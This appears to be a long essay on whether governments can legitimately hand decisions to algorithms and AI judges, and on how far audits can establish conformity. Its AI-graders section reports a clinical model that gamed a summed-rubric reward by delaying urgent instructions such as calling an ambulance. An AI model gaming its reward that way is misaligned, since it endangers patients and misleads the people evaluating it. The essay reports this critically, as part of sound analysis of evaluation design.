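Danaher uses "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to organise information and constrain what people can do. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even when the algorithms make better decisions than officials would.

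Danaher illustrates the danger with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. A claimant who knew only that the tribunal "identifies people who can work" would be in a similar position. Danaher thinks that knowing the purpose isn't enough when a system coerces people. Citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors the system uses, though they don't need to know every detail.

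Danaher also considers the idea behind the relocation objection, that the people who program the system hold the real power. He answers that even the programmers don't fully understand some systems, and that where they do understand a system, citizens are ruled by experts instead of algorithms, which is also a problem. He raises the same worry about human review, because the reviewer either can't follow the system or is an expert whom ordinary citizens can't follow.

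The premise about understanding looks weaker than it did when Danaher wrote about data-mining. A tribunal built on a language model can give a claimant a plain explanation of a refusal and answer questions at any hour. The explanation may not describe what actually produced the refusal, but the same is true of the explanations given by the federal judges who went easier on a likeable defendant and never mentioned it. A published thirty-minute test is also easier to understand than the habits of ten tribunal members. Danaher could fairly respond that he was comparing algorithms with a standard, not with today's officials. He calls the public's existing dependence on experts a compromise that we should overcome if we can.

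He favours a mixed view, on which legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures, and he doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He accepts that a system that catches more tax evaders with less bias might justify some loss of understanding. His argument leaves a gap here, because a criterion could be short, clear and open to anyone's inspection and still come from someone with no right to impose it.

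### Lazar on who may govern

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks what governing power is for, how its holders use it, and what right they have to hold it. He defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. An engineer who picks the thirty-minute test therefore governs claimants, though she may think she is only filling in a missing detail.

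Lazar's example of good decisions without authority is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's choices about what to remove. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But he thinks the board has no authority to govern, because Facebook created it, and authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

He gives two main reasons. First, people disagree deeply about right and wrong, and someone who settles those disagreements for everyone without asking treats the others as less than equals. Second, whoever governs will make mistakes that hurt people, and those people have a weaker complaint if the public authorised the person governing, and that person took proper care, than if the person was self-appointed.

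Lazar also thinks that most theories of authority focus on the wrong question, which is when a state may coerce people. He imagines an online world called Pre-Emptopolis, where the software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there needs to threaten or punish anyone, yet its inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. A ministry could govern in this way with an online claim form. If the form asks how long the claimant can sit but has no space for what happens afterwards, she can't report the two hours she then spends lying down, and she loses the benefit without having disobeyed any rule.

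In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the people governing them do so legitimately and with proper authority. In *Lecture II* (2024), he asks those who govern to state where their authority comes from and publish their rules before they use them. The ministry could easily do this for the tribunal by publishing every threshold and weight, with the name of the body that chose it and the legal power that body relied on.

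Democratic authorisation is usually very indirect, which is a problem for Lazar's account. Voters elect a parliament, which supports a minister, who appoints officials, who appoint a human tribunal member, and nobody votes on how strict that member should be. If that many steps can confer authority, one more apparently can too, so the minister could give authority to a software company's engineers by signing a contract with the company.

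*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) accepts chains of authorisation, but only if they run unbroken through institutions under legitimate control. Having one AI system review another makes the chain longer without ending it in a person who understands the decision and answers for it. This restriction seems right, and it rules out the engineer's blank. A minister who signs a contract without knowing that it contains a thirty-minute test hasn't authorised the test in any useful sense, because she can't defend it in parliament and wouldn't know to reverse it.

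### Agencies and their suppliers

Suppliers can have more influence over decisions than any official. Lazar observes that an individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, the risk tool in the dispute over error rates, could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

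Smaller choices about criteria are well documented at the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone phones to report that a child may be neglected. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to take the child into care within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate the family.

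In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues argued that several design choices the tool's developers had presented as technical worked as policies. One was the choice to use records from the county jail, juvenile probation and public behavioural health services. A parent's old contact with any of these could count against the family years later, and the parent could do nothing to remove the record, whereas families who paid for private therapy left no such record.

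Another choice was to show staff only the highest score in a household with several children, although the tool scores each child. Suppose that 10% of children score 19 or 20, and that siblings' scores are independent. A household with one child then has a 10% chance of showing a score that high, and a household with four has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). Siblings' scores are in fact similar, so the real difference would be smaller. The rule has a justification, since an agency that averaged the scores could miss a child in serious danger whose three siblings are safe. But it is also a decision to look more closely at large families, and an elected official who announced that policy would expect to be questioned about it.

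The county was more open than most. It published reports on the tool and commissioned an ethical review, and its staff, not the tool, decide whom to investigate. That makes the study better evidence that value choices move to designers, because they moved even where officials were trying to be careful. The study doesn't establish that the developers hid anything. For a more ordinary explanation, the economist Weyl (2019) suggests in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* that a group of experts can miss the political weight of assumptions it regards as purely technical, because its members share the same politics.

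### AI companies

A ministry that builds its tribunal on a commercial language model also gets criteria it did not choose, such as those in Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Lazar describes Claude's first constitution as a "charming hodgepodge", which mixed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service without ranking them. Because the model had to determine how the principles fitted together, he concludes that both the model and the company were exercising power over users.

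Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is a long essay that gives reasons and sets priorities, so his complaint about the missing order no longer applies, but his complaint about authority does, because Anthropic's staff wrote the document and the company decides when to change it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. A ministry would count as one of those businesses. If its specification conflicted with OpenAI's rules, the model's training would favour OpenAI's, and parliament's authority over the ministry wouldn't change that.

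The companies have a decent case for setting the criteria for their own chatbots. They have to train their models to behave in some way, much as a newspaper needs an editorial policy, and a user who dislikes the result can go elsewhere. A claimant whose disability claim is decided by an AI judge doesn't have that option, because she can't take the claim to another tribunal. Both companies have also asked members of the public about their rules, in the experiments described earlier, but kept the final decision.

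More elaborate procedures might not change this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes how online platforms write law-like rules, offer appeals and set up court-like boards. These imitations can justify how a company uses its power, but not its right to hold that power. The paper recommends binding public law and ways for the people affected to contest the rules. A government could partly achieve this by refusing to buy any model whose relevant priorities the government can't set itself.

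### Standards committees and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts such requirements into legislation. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, meaning they are legal but subject to extra duties. These include systems intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts, and similar systems in arbitration. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is excluded. The Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so an AI judge in the disability tribunal would probably be high-risk on both grounds. A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, states that final decision-making in court must remain a human activity.

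The Act's duties contain many words like "reasonably". A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Its provider must reduce the risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The legislators didn't specify how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, and could hardly have done so, since the same sentence has to cover courts, schools and border posts.

Much of the detail is left to European standards. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the duties the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to show that their method is good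 enough, so most will probably use the standard.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, and that the European Parliament has no veto there and groups representing the public have little experience or influence. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and a charity for people with back pain can't pay an engineer to attend them all, as a large software company can.

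Defenders of the system can point out that the Commission writes the request and checks the result, and that governments can object to a standard. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2024 that standards of this kind are part of EU law and that the public interest requires free access to them, which meets part of Lazar's publicity requirement. And a committee can avoid most value choices by standardising the process. It might require every provider to choose an acceptable error rate and record its reasons. This would keep private committees from making policy for a continent, but the legislature, the Commission and the committee would each have passed on the decision about how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, leaving it to the provider.

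The standards are also late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Because the standards were unfinished, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and benefits. The legislature's willingness to change its timetable to fit the standards committee's is a small sign that the authority lies with the committee.

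### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella responsibility for public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's services website. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama promised that the system would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes a plan for Diella to assess every bid independently and objectively.

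The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. In a statement quoted by Tirana Times, they allege that such coercion let preselected companies win.

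No court has found these allegations to be true. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two company owners, but had indicted nobody. IntelliNews notes that the contracts under suspicion do not include Diella's own development, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone tampered with the system. In October the former director was still under investigation. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports a suspicion, relevant here whether or not it proves correct, that the criteria in some high-value tenders favoured particular companies.

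The government's plans for Diella have shifted. On 10 November 2026, Rama still aimed for AI to carry out procurement entirely, according to Aleksi's (2026) *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. A week later, he gave a speech presenting a new model in which a central purchasing body buys on behalf of the ministries. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* summarises the government's plan as technology supporting every stage while humans continue to make the decisions. In the same speech, Rama said that Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Work on the new system was about to begin. The economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is autumn 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

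So Diella does not award contracts today, and under the November plan it never would. But a person can control who wins a contract without making the award. Suppose two companies bid to supply the disability tribunal's software (the figures are invented). Each bid gets points for quality and points for price. The price points are the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, times 100.

| | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 60% |
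|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €1.0 million | 100 | 60 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Company B | €1.2 million | 83.3 | 90 | 85.3 | 86.0 |

Company A might win a contract if price counts for 70% of the score, and company B might win if it counts for 60%. Both weights are ordinary. An official who knows roughly what the two companies will offer can pick the winner by picking the weight, and even an evaluator that no one could bribe would then award the contract to the official's friend every time. Requiring bidders to have five years' experience with some obscure program would secure that result even more reliably.

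Rama's promise was about the evaluator, but the suspicion that Gazeta Shqip reports is about the criteria. If human officials write the criteria, they keep the power that a corrupt official would want most. If Diella drafts them, the power goes to whoever decides what Diella treats as a good specification, and it isn't clear whether that would be the purchasing body, the agency that built the system, or the prime minister's office, which supervises the agency. The human who signs the award would have the least influence.

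Diella could still do some good. Software that compared every specification with thousands of earlier ones might flag any that only one company in the country could meet, and officials would find it harder to rig a tender if they had to justify ignoring the warning. The measures of success need the same care, though. In his November speech, Rama pointed out that only 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The share of single-bidder contracts is a sensible proxy for competition in general, but prosecutors allege that some companies took part in the agency's tenders only for show. A tender with one preselected winner and two sham bidders would still count as competitive by that measure.

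### Could a legislature adopt the criteria?

The obvious remedy is for an elected legislature to adopt the criteria in public, for example by writing the ratio of wrongful refusals to days of delay into the disability statute. Voters who thought the ratio too harsh would then know who was responsible for it. Adopting the criteria this way would satisfy Lazar's demand for democratic authorisation and most of Estlund's demand for public justification.

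I think letting elected officials vote on the criteria is a good but partial remedy, and governments could use it far more often. Nothing prevented Allegheny County's elected officials from voting on whether the tool should show a household's highest score or its average. Amsterdam's council could have voted on which definition of fairness its welfare model had to meet, since the choice can be explained on one page.

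Statutes are often vague on purpose. In a parliament of 100 members, 40 might want to refuse benefit to anyone who can sit for thirty minutes, 35 might want the test to be two hours, and 25 might want a doctor to decide each case. If every member prefers the word "reasonably" to another camp's test, each test loses to the vague wording by at least 60 votes to 40, and parliament passes "could reasonably take paid work". A human tribunal can apply that phrase case by case, and its members will lean in different directions. If an engineer replaces the phrase with the thirty-minute test, 40 members get a rule that parliament would have rejected, possibly without the other 60 ever finding out.

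The honest response would be to send the question back to parliament, but parliament might fail to agree again. In many legal systems, the legislature can then give a minister the power to make detailed regulations. The minister publishes a draft for comment, and the legislature can reject it. A thirty-minute test set this way would have a named author who could lose her job over it. However, the procedure depends on somebody paying attention. Albania's public consultation on its draft AI law closed in June with one comment, according to Ngrihu Media's *Kryeministri njofton Programin Kombëtar për inteligjencën artificiale*.

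Legislators also have limited attention. If they approve a 300-page specification that none of them has read, they give it legal authority, but Danaher would say that they have handed the decision to whoever wrote it. Weyl argues that experts should have to present their designs simply enough for outsiders to criticise and rework them, as part of the design work. For the tribunal, that might mean a list of the ten choices that change the most decisions, each with an example of a claimant who would win under one option and lose under another. Somebody has to choose the ten, and a vendor would be tempted to leave out the one that parliament would mind most, but an opposition party with its own engineer could catch the omission.

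No list of criteria will be complete if the tribunal runs on a language model. Parliament can fix the ratio, the sitting test and the cut-off, but the model will still have to decide whether a doctor's phrase such as "manages light tasks" means that the claimant can work. Thousands of small interpretations like this could make the tribunal stricter or more generous than anyone voted for. Human members also make such interpretations, but parliament gave them personally the authority to do so. To give a model that authority, parliament would have to approve the model as well as the criteria, and then approve each new version.

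## What an audit can and cannot establish

Suppose parliament approves a specification for the disability tribunal that includes the thirty-minute sitting test, and pays independent auditors to check the tribunal's decisions. The auditors mark the refusal of the claimant with back pain as correct because she can sit for forty minutes. Some of them may think the test is bad, but their task is only to check whether the decisions follow the specification.

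A system conforms if it meets its stated criteria, and those criteria are adequate if they are the right ones. Audits typically assess conformity, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson's *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Someone who wants AI judges can therefore accept that adequacy depends on values and still argue that conformity is a matter of fact. This argument is mostly right, but it oversimplifies conformity.

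### What a pass depends on

Suppose the specification limits wrongful refusals to 2% of all refusals, and the auditors re-examine 500 randomly chosen refusals. (The figures for the tribunal are invented throughout.) By the usual 5% convention, four wrongful refusals or fewer would show that the tribunal meets the limit, and sixteen or more would show that it doesn't. Five to fifteen would show neither. If the auditors find ten, the tribunal passes if they have to prove a breach and fails if the ministry has to prove compliance. The 2% limit doesn't settle who has to prove what. That depends on which mistake would be worse, as Rudner argued about scientists.

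Auditors must also decide what to audit. If they test only the model, by giving it complete files and checking whether it applies the specification, they will miss a claim form with no question about what happens after forty minutes of sitting, although the form may cause more wrongful refusals than the model does. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives a medical example of this problem, an audit of AI systems for diagnosing skin cancer that measured only the models' accuracy.

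A 2% limit on failures counts serious and minor ones equally. Ten wrongful refusals that other officials reverse within a week are less bad than one that leaves a dying man without money. The auditors could grade failures by seriousness, but they would need a scale, and the specification may not contain one.

#### Two ratios from the same claims

Suppose the auditors next compare claimants who have physical conditions with claimants who have mental illnesses:

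| | Mental illness | Physical condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90% | 96% | 0.94 |
| Refused | 10% | 4% | 2.5 |

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The tribunal passes easily, because the approval rate for claimants with a mental illness is 0.94 times the rate for other claimants. But claimants with a mental illness are also two and a half times as likely to be refused. Both figures are accurate, so the ministry could truthfully publish the first and a mental health charity the second.

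The four-fifths rule comes from hiring, where most applicants are usually rejected. An employer that hired 10% of one group and 4% of another would have a ratio of 0.4, well below the 0.8 the rule requires. When most people succeed, the same test is very lenient. If the tribunal approved 96% of physical claims, it would pass until approvals for mental illness fell below 76.8%. It would then be refusing 23.2% of mental illness claims, nearly six times the 4% refusal rate for physical claims. An auditor who applies the rule to benefits is therefore choosing how much disparity to tolerate, perhaps without noticing.

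The result also depends on which groups the audit compares and how large the sample is. A comparison of men with women might have shown no gap. And if the sample includes only 50 people with mental illnesses, a 10% refusal rate means five refusals, and reversing two of them would lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.5.

Neither ratio shows that the tribunal treated anyone wrongly, because one group's claims might be weaker. To find out, the auditors would have to compare wrongful refusals across the groups, and they would need reference answers to identify those refusals. Someone would also have to decide which error rates to equalise, since an imperfect system can't equalise all of them when base rates differ.

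### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of this sort since July 2023 for employers that use software to screen or rank candidates for jobs in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and reports the ratios between those rates. The law doesn't require the auditor to check how the tool treats disabled or older candidates.

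The law sets no passing score, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 would comply by publishing that figure, although doing so might help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave it to the auditor, or to some standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can leave out data from particular periods, provided the employer discloses this.

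Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. Under the 2023 rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company needs an audit if it gives the software's score 35% of the weight in its decision, the interview 33% and references 32%, but not if it gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each.

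In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. According to the study, nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a public report were breaking the law. An employer without one may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the rules, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. The study's term for this public ignorance is "null compliance".

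Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the software is fair by that measure, or that employers with worse figures did not publish them. Those employers had good reason not to, because a discrimination suit can cost far more than the maximum fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500).

Even official inspectors disagreed about which companies were complying with New York City's Local Law 144. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent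 Bronx (2025). The city may also miss AI tools used by its own departments, since it relies on them to report those tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### DNA software that passed

Local Law 144 tells auditors which ratio to calculate, but a standard can be much vaguer. One example is a standard for testing the software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixed DNA samples. An analyst enters the crime-scene data, the suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the mixture. The software calculates how much better the evidence fits the theory that the suspect contributed than the theory that he didn't. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for this testing, ASB 018,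 in 2020.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five public audit reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs, with the standard. All five audits complied when they read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed. But none of the audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of DNA sample, which Jin and colleagues consider the main purpose of such an audit.

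Only one of the reports claims to follow ASB 018, and three predate it, so the study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories behave under it. Jin and colleagues also had to infer the standard's goals from its definitions and a factsheet, because the board never listed them.

In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in some of those mixtures the results wrongly counted against a true contributor. Two other laboratories avoided this source of error by giving the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. Maryland's audit found that the software wrongly implicated people up to 1.3% of the time and missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. It concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not specified the expected error rates. Two of the reports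 described certain errors as "not unexpected" or as no failure of the software.

Laboratories can test their software differently and still comply with the standard because its requirements are loosely worded. A laboratory must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors and perform "sufficient" studies. For example, one laboratory tested the software's consistency on eight mixtures and another tested it on one.

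Judges rely on these audits. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, in favour of admitting the software's results. In two others, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested, a ruling that is possible only if someone has written that range down.

Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to define acceptable performance for itself beforehand, precisely enough for an outsider to tell when the software has failed. That would make conformity much easier to check, but it would not help a laboratory decide whether a 1.3% false positive rate is acceptable. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor may well disagree about that, which is the sort of reason Jin and colleagues would have defence lawyers help write the standard.

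### Who writes the auditors' criteria

Many proposals for auditing AI have no shared standard. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Fewer than 5% of them (at most two) cited an established standard or certification. The 58 documents together proposed assessing 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. The review covers publications found in November 2024, and about two-thirds of them propose an audit method rather than apply one, so current practice may differ.

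The most ambitious plan for fixing this is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models. Each audit would apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. The paper acknowledges that no generally accepted criteria exist yet in enough detail, and it calls for stakeholders to help write them so that they have some legitimacy.

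They also want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria for success, so that a company can't restrict them to the tests it expects to pass. This seems wise, but it means the auditors also help design the standard. If the auditors of the disability tribunal decide that a ratio of refusals above 2 is a failure, they have set a policy that parliament never voted on.

Pre-registration requires auditors to publish their questions, metrics and pass marks before they see any results, so they can't pick the approval ratio after learning that the refusal ratio looks bad. But it doesn't stop an auditor who sincerely prefers the approval ratio from registering it at the start.

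How auditors are paid is a further problem. In New York the employer picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues note has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They would forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract could still be tempted to choose a more lenient tolerance, and no individual choice would look dishonest.

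### AI graders as auditors

A tribunal that decides 200,000 claims a year produces more letters than any audit team can read, so the ministry will probably want an AI grader to help. The grader works from a rubric, a written list of things to look for. A rubric for refusal letters might give one point each for stating the legal test, naming the medical evidence, explaining why the tribunal discounted any contrary evidence, and giving the appeal deadline. The grader compares the letter with the file, marks each item and adds up the points.

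A letter with no deadline and a letter with no explanation both score three out of four under this rubric. By giving each item one point, the person who wrote the rubric made a value judgement that these omissions are equally bad. The consequences get worse if engineers train the tribunal on the scores. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model whose training reward summed the items in a rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, because it could make up the lost points with extra advice. By doctors' separate criteria, its answers were less appropriate after training than before.

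Graders are also bad at noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine software that writes up a patient's visit and leaves out the warning to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In research they cite, eight grader designs were only slightly better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, though they caught added or altered facts well. Telling the graders to check for completeness hardly helped, but making them look for each fact from the conversation in turn helped somewhat. For the tribunal, this suggests having a grader list every finding in the doctor's report and search for each one in the letter.

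A small change in a grader's instructions can greatly change an audit's results. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The public could learn very little from either figure without knowing the instruction used.

A high rate of agreement with human reviewers can be misleading too. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrongful, a grader that approves every refusal agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore ask for the number of failures the grader caught and missed, as well as the agreement rate.

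#### Criteria that change during grading

All of this assumes that people know what they want the grader to look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied people writing criteria for AI graders and found that participants revised their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what those criteria were. The study was small, with nine practitioners, but many people who have marked essays will recognise the experience.

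Chisholm's problem of the criterion arises in routine work. An official might begin by rewarding short refusal letters, read thirty, and realise that the shortest leave out the reason for the refusal. Changing the rubric at that point improves it. But an auditor who could change it at any time could also change it so that a failing system passes.

A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers revise the rubric on a practice set, then freeze the rubric and the grader's model and instructions before testing the tribunal on unused claims. The reviewers would also have to regrade the practice letters they marked under the old rubric. Any kind of failure that never appeared in the practice set would still go undetected.

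#### When several ratings are defensible

Freezing the rubric doesn't make reviewers agree about how to apply it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which three academic urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations. They used the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement about which warnings were meaningful was only slight to fair. The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference answers.

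Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend treating two kinds of criteria differently. A note either contains the emergency instruction or it doesn't, so if two doctors disagree, one has made a mistake and a third can correct it. But two careful doctors can disagree about whether a note is complete enough without either being wrong. In that case an audit should keep both ratings and report whether the grader's rating falls within the range of the doctors' ratings, and whether the conclusion would change under a different defensible set of ratings.

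In the tribunal example, the appeal deadline belongs in the same group as the emergency instruction, while "could reasonably take paid work" belongs with completeness. People will disagree about where some items belong, and a rubric's author may be tempted to drop them. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubrics can narrow towards whatever people can label reliably. The thirty-minute sitting test is attractive because people can apply it reliably.

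### Running the audit again under rival criteria

The best defence of auditing extends this last recommendation from ratings to criteria. An auditor can count wrongful refusals under a stated definition without knowing how bad they are. Anyone who repeats the count with the same definition and data should get the same answer, whatever their politics. The auditor can then repeat the count under a rival definition and report whether the verdict changes.

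Take versions A and B from the ministry's pilot. Version A answers in two days and version B in nine, so over 1,000 claims B adds 7,000 days of waiting. The auditors count wrongful refusals under three definitions of who is entitled to the benefit:

| Who is entitled | Wrongful refusals by A | Wrongful refusals by B | Days of delay per wrongful refusal above which B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can't sit for thirty minutes | 48 | 20 | 250 |
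| Anyone most human members would accept | 60 | 50 | 700 |
| Anyone who can't sit for two hours | 130 | 60 | 100 |

The last column is 7,000 divided by the difference between A and B. If parliament thinks one wrongful refusal is as bad as 30 days of delay, it should choose A whichever definition of sitting it uses, and if it thinks one is as bad as 1,000 days, it should choose B under every definition. At 200 days the choice depends on the definition, with B better under the two-hour test and A better under the other two.

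This is close to Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and let other people apply their own values. It also gives the public a list of the disagreements that affect the result, which an ordinary pass or fail can't provide. *Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) offers a simple format for such reports, which is to state the share of a system's decisions that meet a given ethical standard. A critic can keep the formula and substitute another standard. The format doesn't require people to agree on what ethical concepts like fairness mean, and Waters and colleagues concede that they may never agree.

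The auditors still choose which rival criteria to run. The table ignores people who received the benefit without being entitled to it, which a taxpayers' group might object to. One remedy is to let each interested party nominate a criterion, so that the ministry, a disability charity and the opposition would each have a row in the table. The auditors would have to run every nomination, including any they thought unreasonable.

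A table with too many rows would let a minister quote whichever result looked best. Three definitions, four samples, three ways of grouping claimants and two ratios make 72 combinations. Parliament could avoid this problem by naming one combination in advance as the official test and publishing the others beside it. Choosing that combination would be a value judgement, but voters could see it and remove the people who made it.

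### The data and access this would need

For a rerun, the auditors need the individual claims, because they can't re-sort totals under a new definition. For each claim, they need everything the system received, its decision and reasons, the dates, and the model's version and settings. To test a rival criterion that changes the tribunal's instructions, they also need to be able to run the same model again.

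Few published AI tests would meet these conditions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 reported results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

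Ministries can't count on suppliers to volunteer the missing information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 forms in which companies answered 23 standard questions about AI systems they sell to American local governments. The answers often lacked the detail an agency would need to judge the system, partly because suppliers saw the form as marketing or worried about lawsuits and competitors. A government has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than afterwards, so it should write the auditors' access into the contract.

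An off-the-shelf test won't fill the gap either. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 papers for a benchmark that used realistic public-sector tasks, linked them into whole processes, and reported cost and fairness as well as performance. They found none that met all their criteria, so the ministry would have to build its test from its own claims.

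People would have to decide those claims again, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. If three tribunal members each reviewed the same 1,000 files independently, at forty minutes per file, the work would take 2,000 hours in total, a little more than a year of one person's time. A tribunal with 200,000 claims a year could spare that time. The auditors should keep all three answers, because recording only the majority view would hide the cases where the definition matters.

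Medical files are private, and suppliers will want to protect their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Amsterdam's officials gave journalists only totals, which protects claimants well but requires auditors to trust the officials who run the tests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, based on how much the auditors have to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

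Any result would also expire when the supplier changed the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse automatically after an important change, but they admit that there is no consensus on which changes are important. A ministry could keep the 1,000 files as a fixed test and rerun it with each version. It would need to add new claims regularly and withhold some from the engineers, in case the tribunal became good only at those 1,000 files.

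Some reruns would be impossible even with full access. Suppose the charity nominates a criterion under which anyone who needs to lie down for more than an hour after sitting counts as unable to work. The claim form has no question about that. The auditors could read all 200,000 files and still not know how many people the tribunal had wrongly refused by that standard. They would have to contact the claimants to find out.

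## Whether designers' choices are better or worse than officials' discretion

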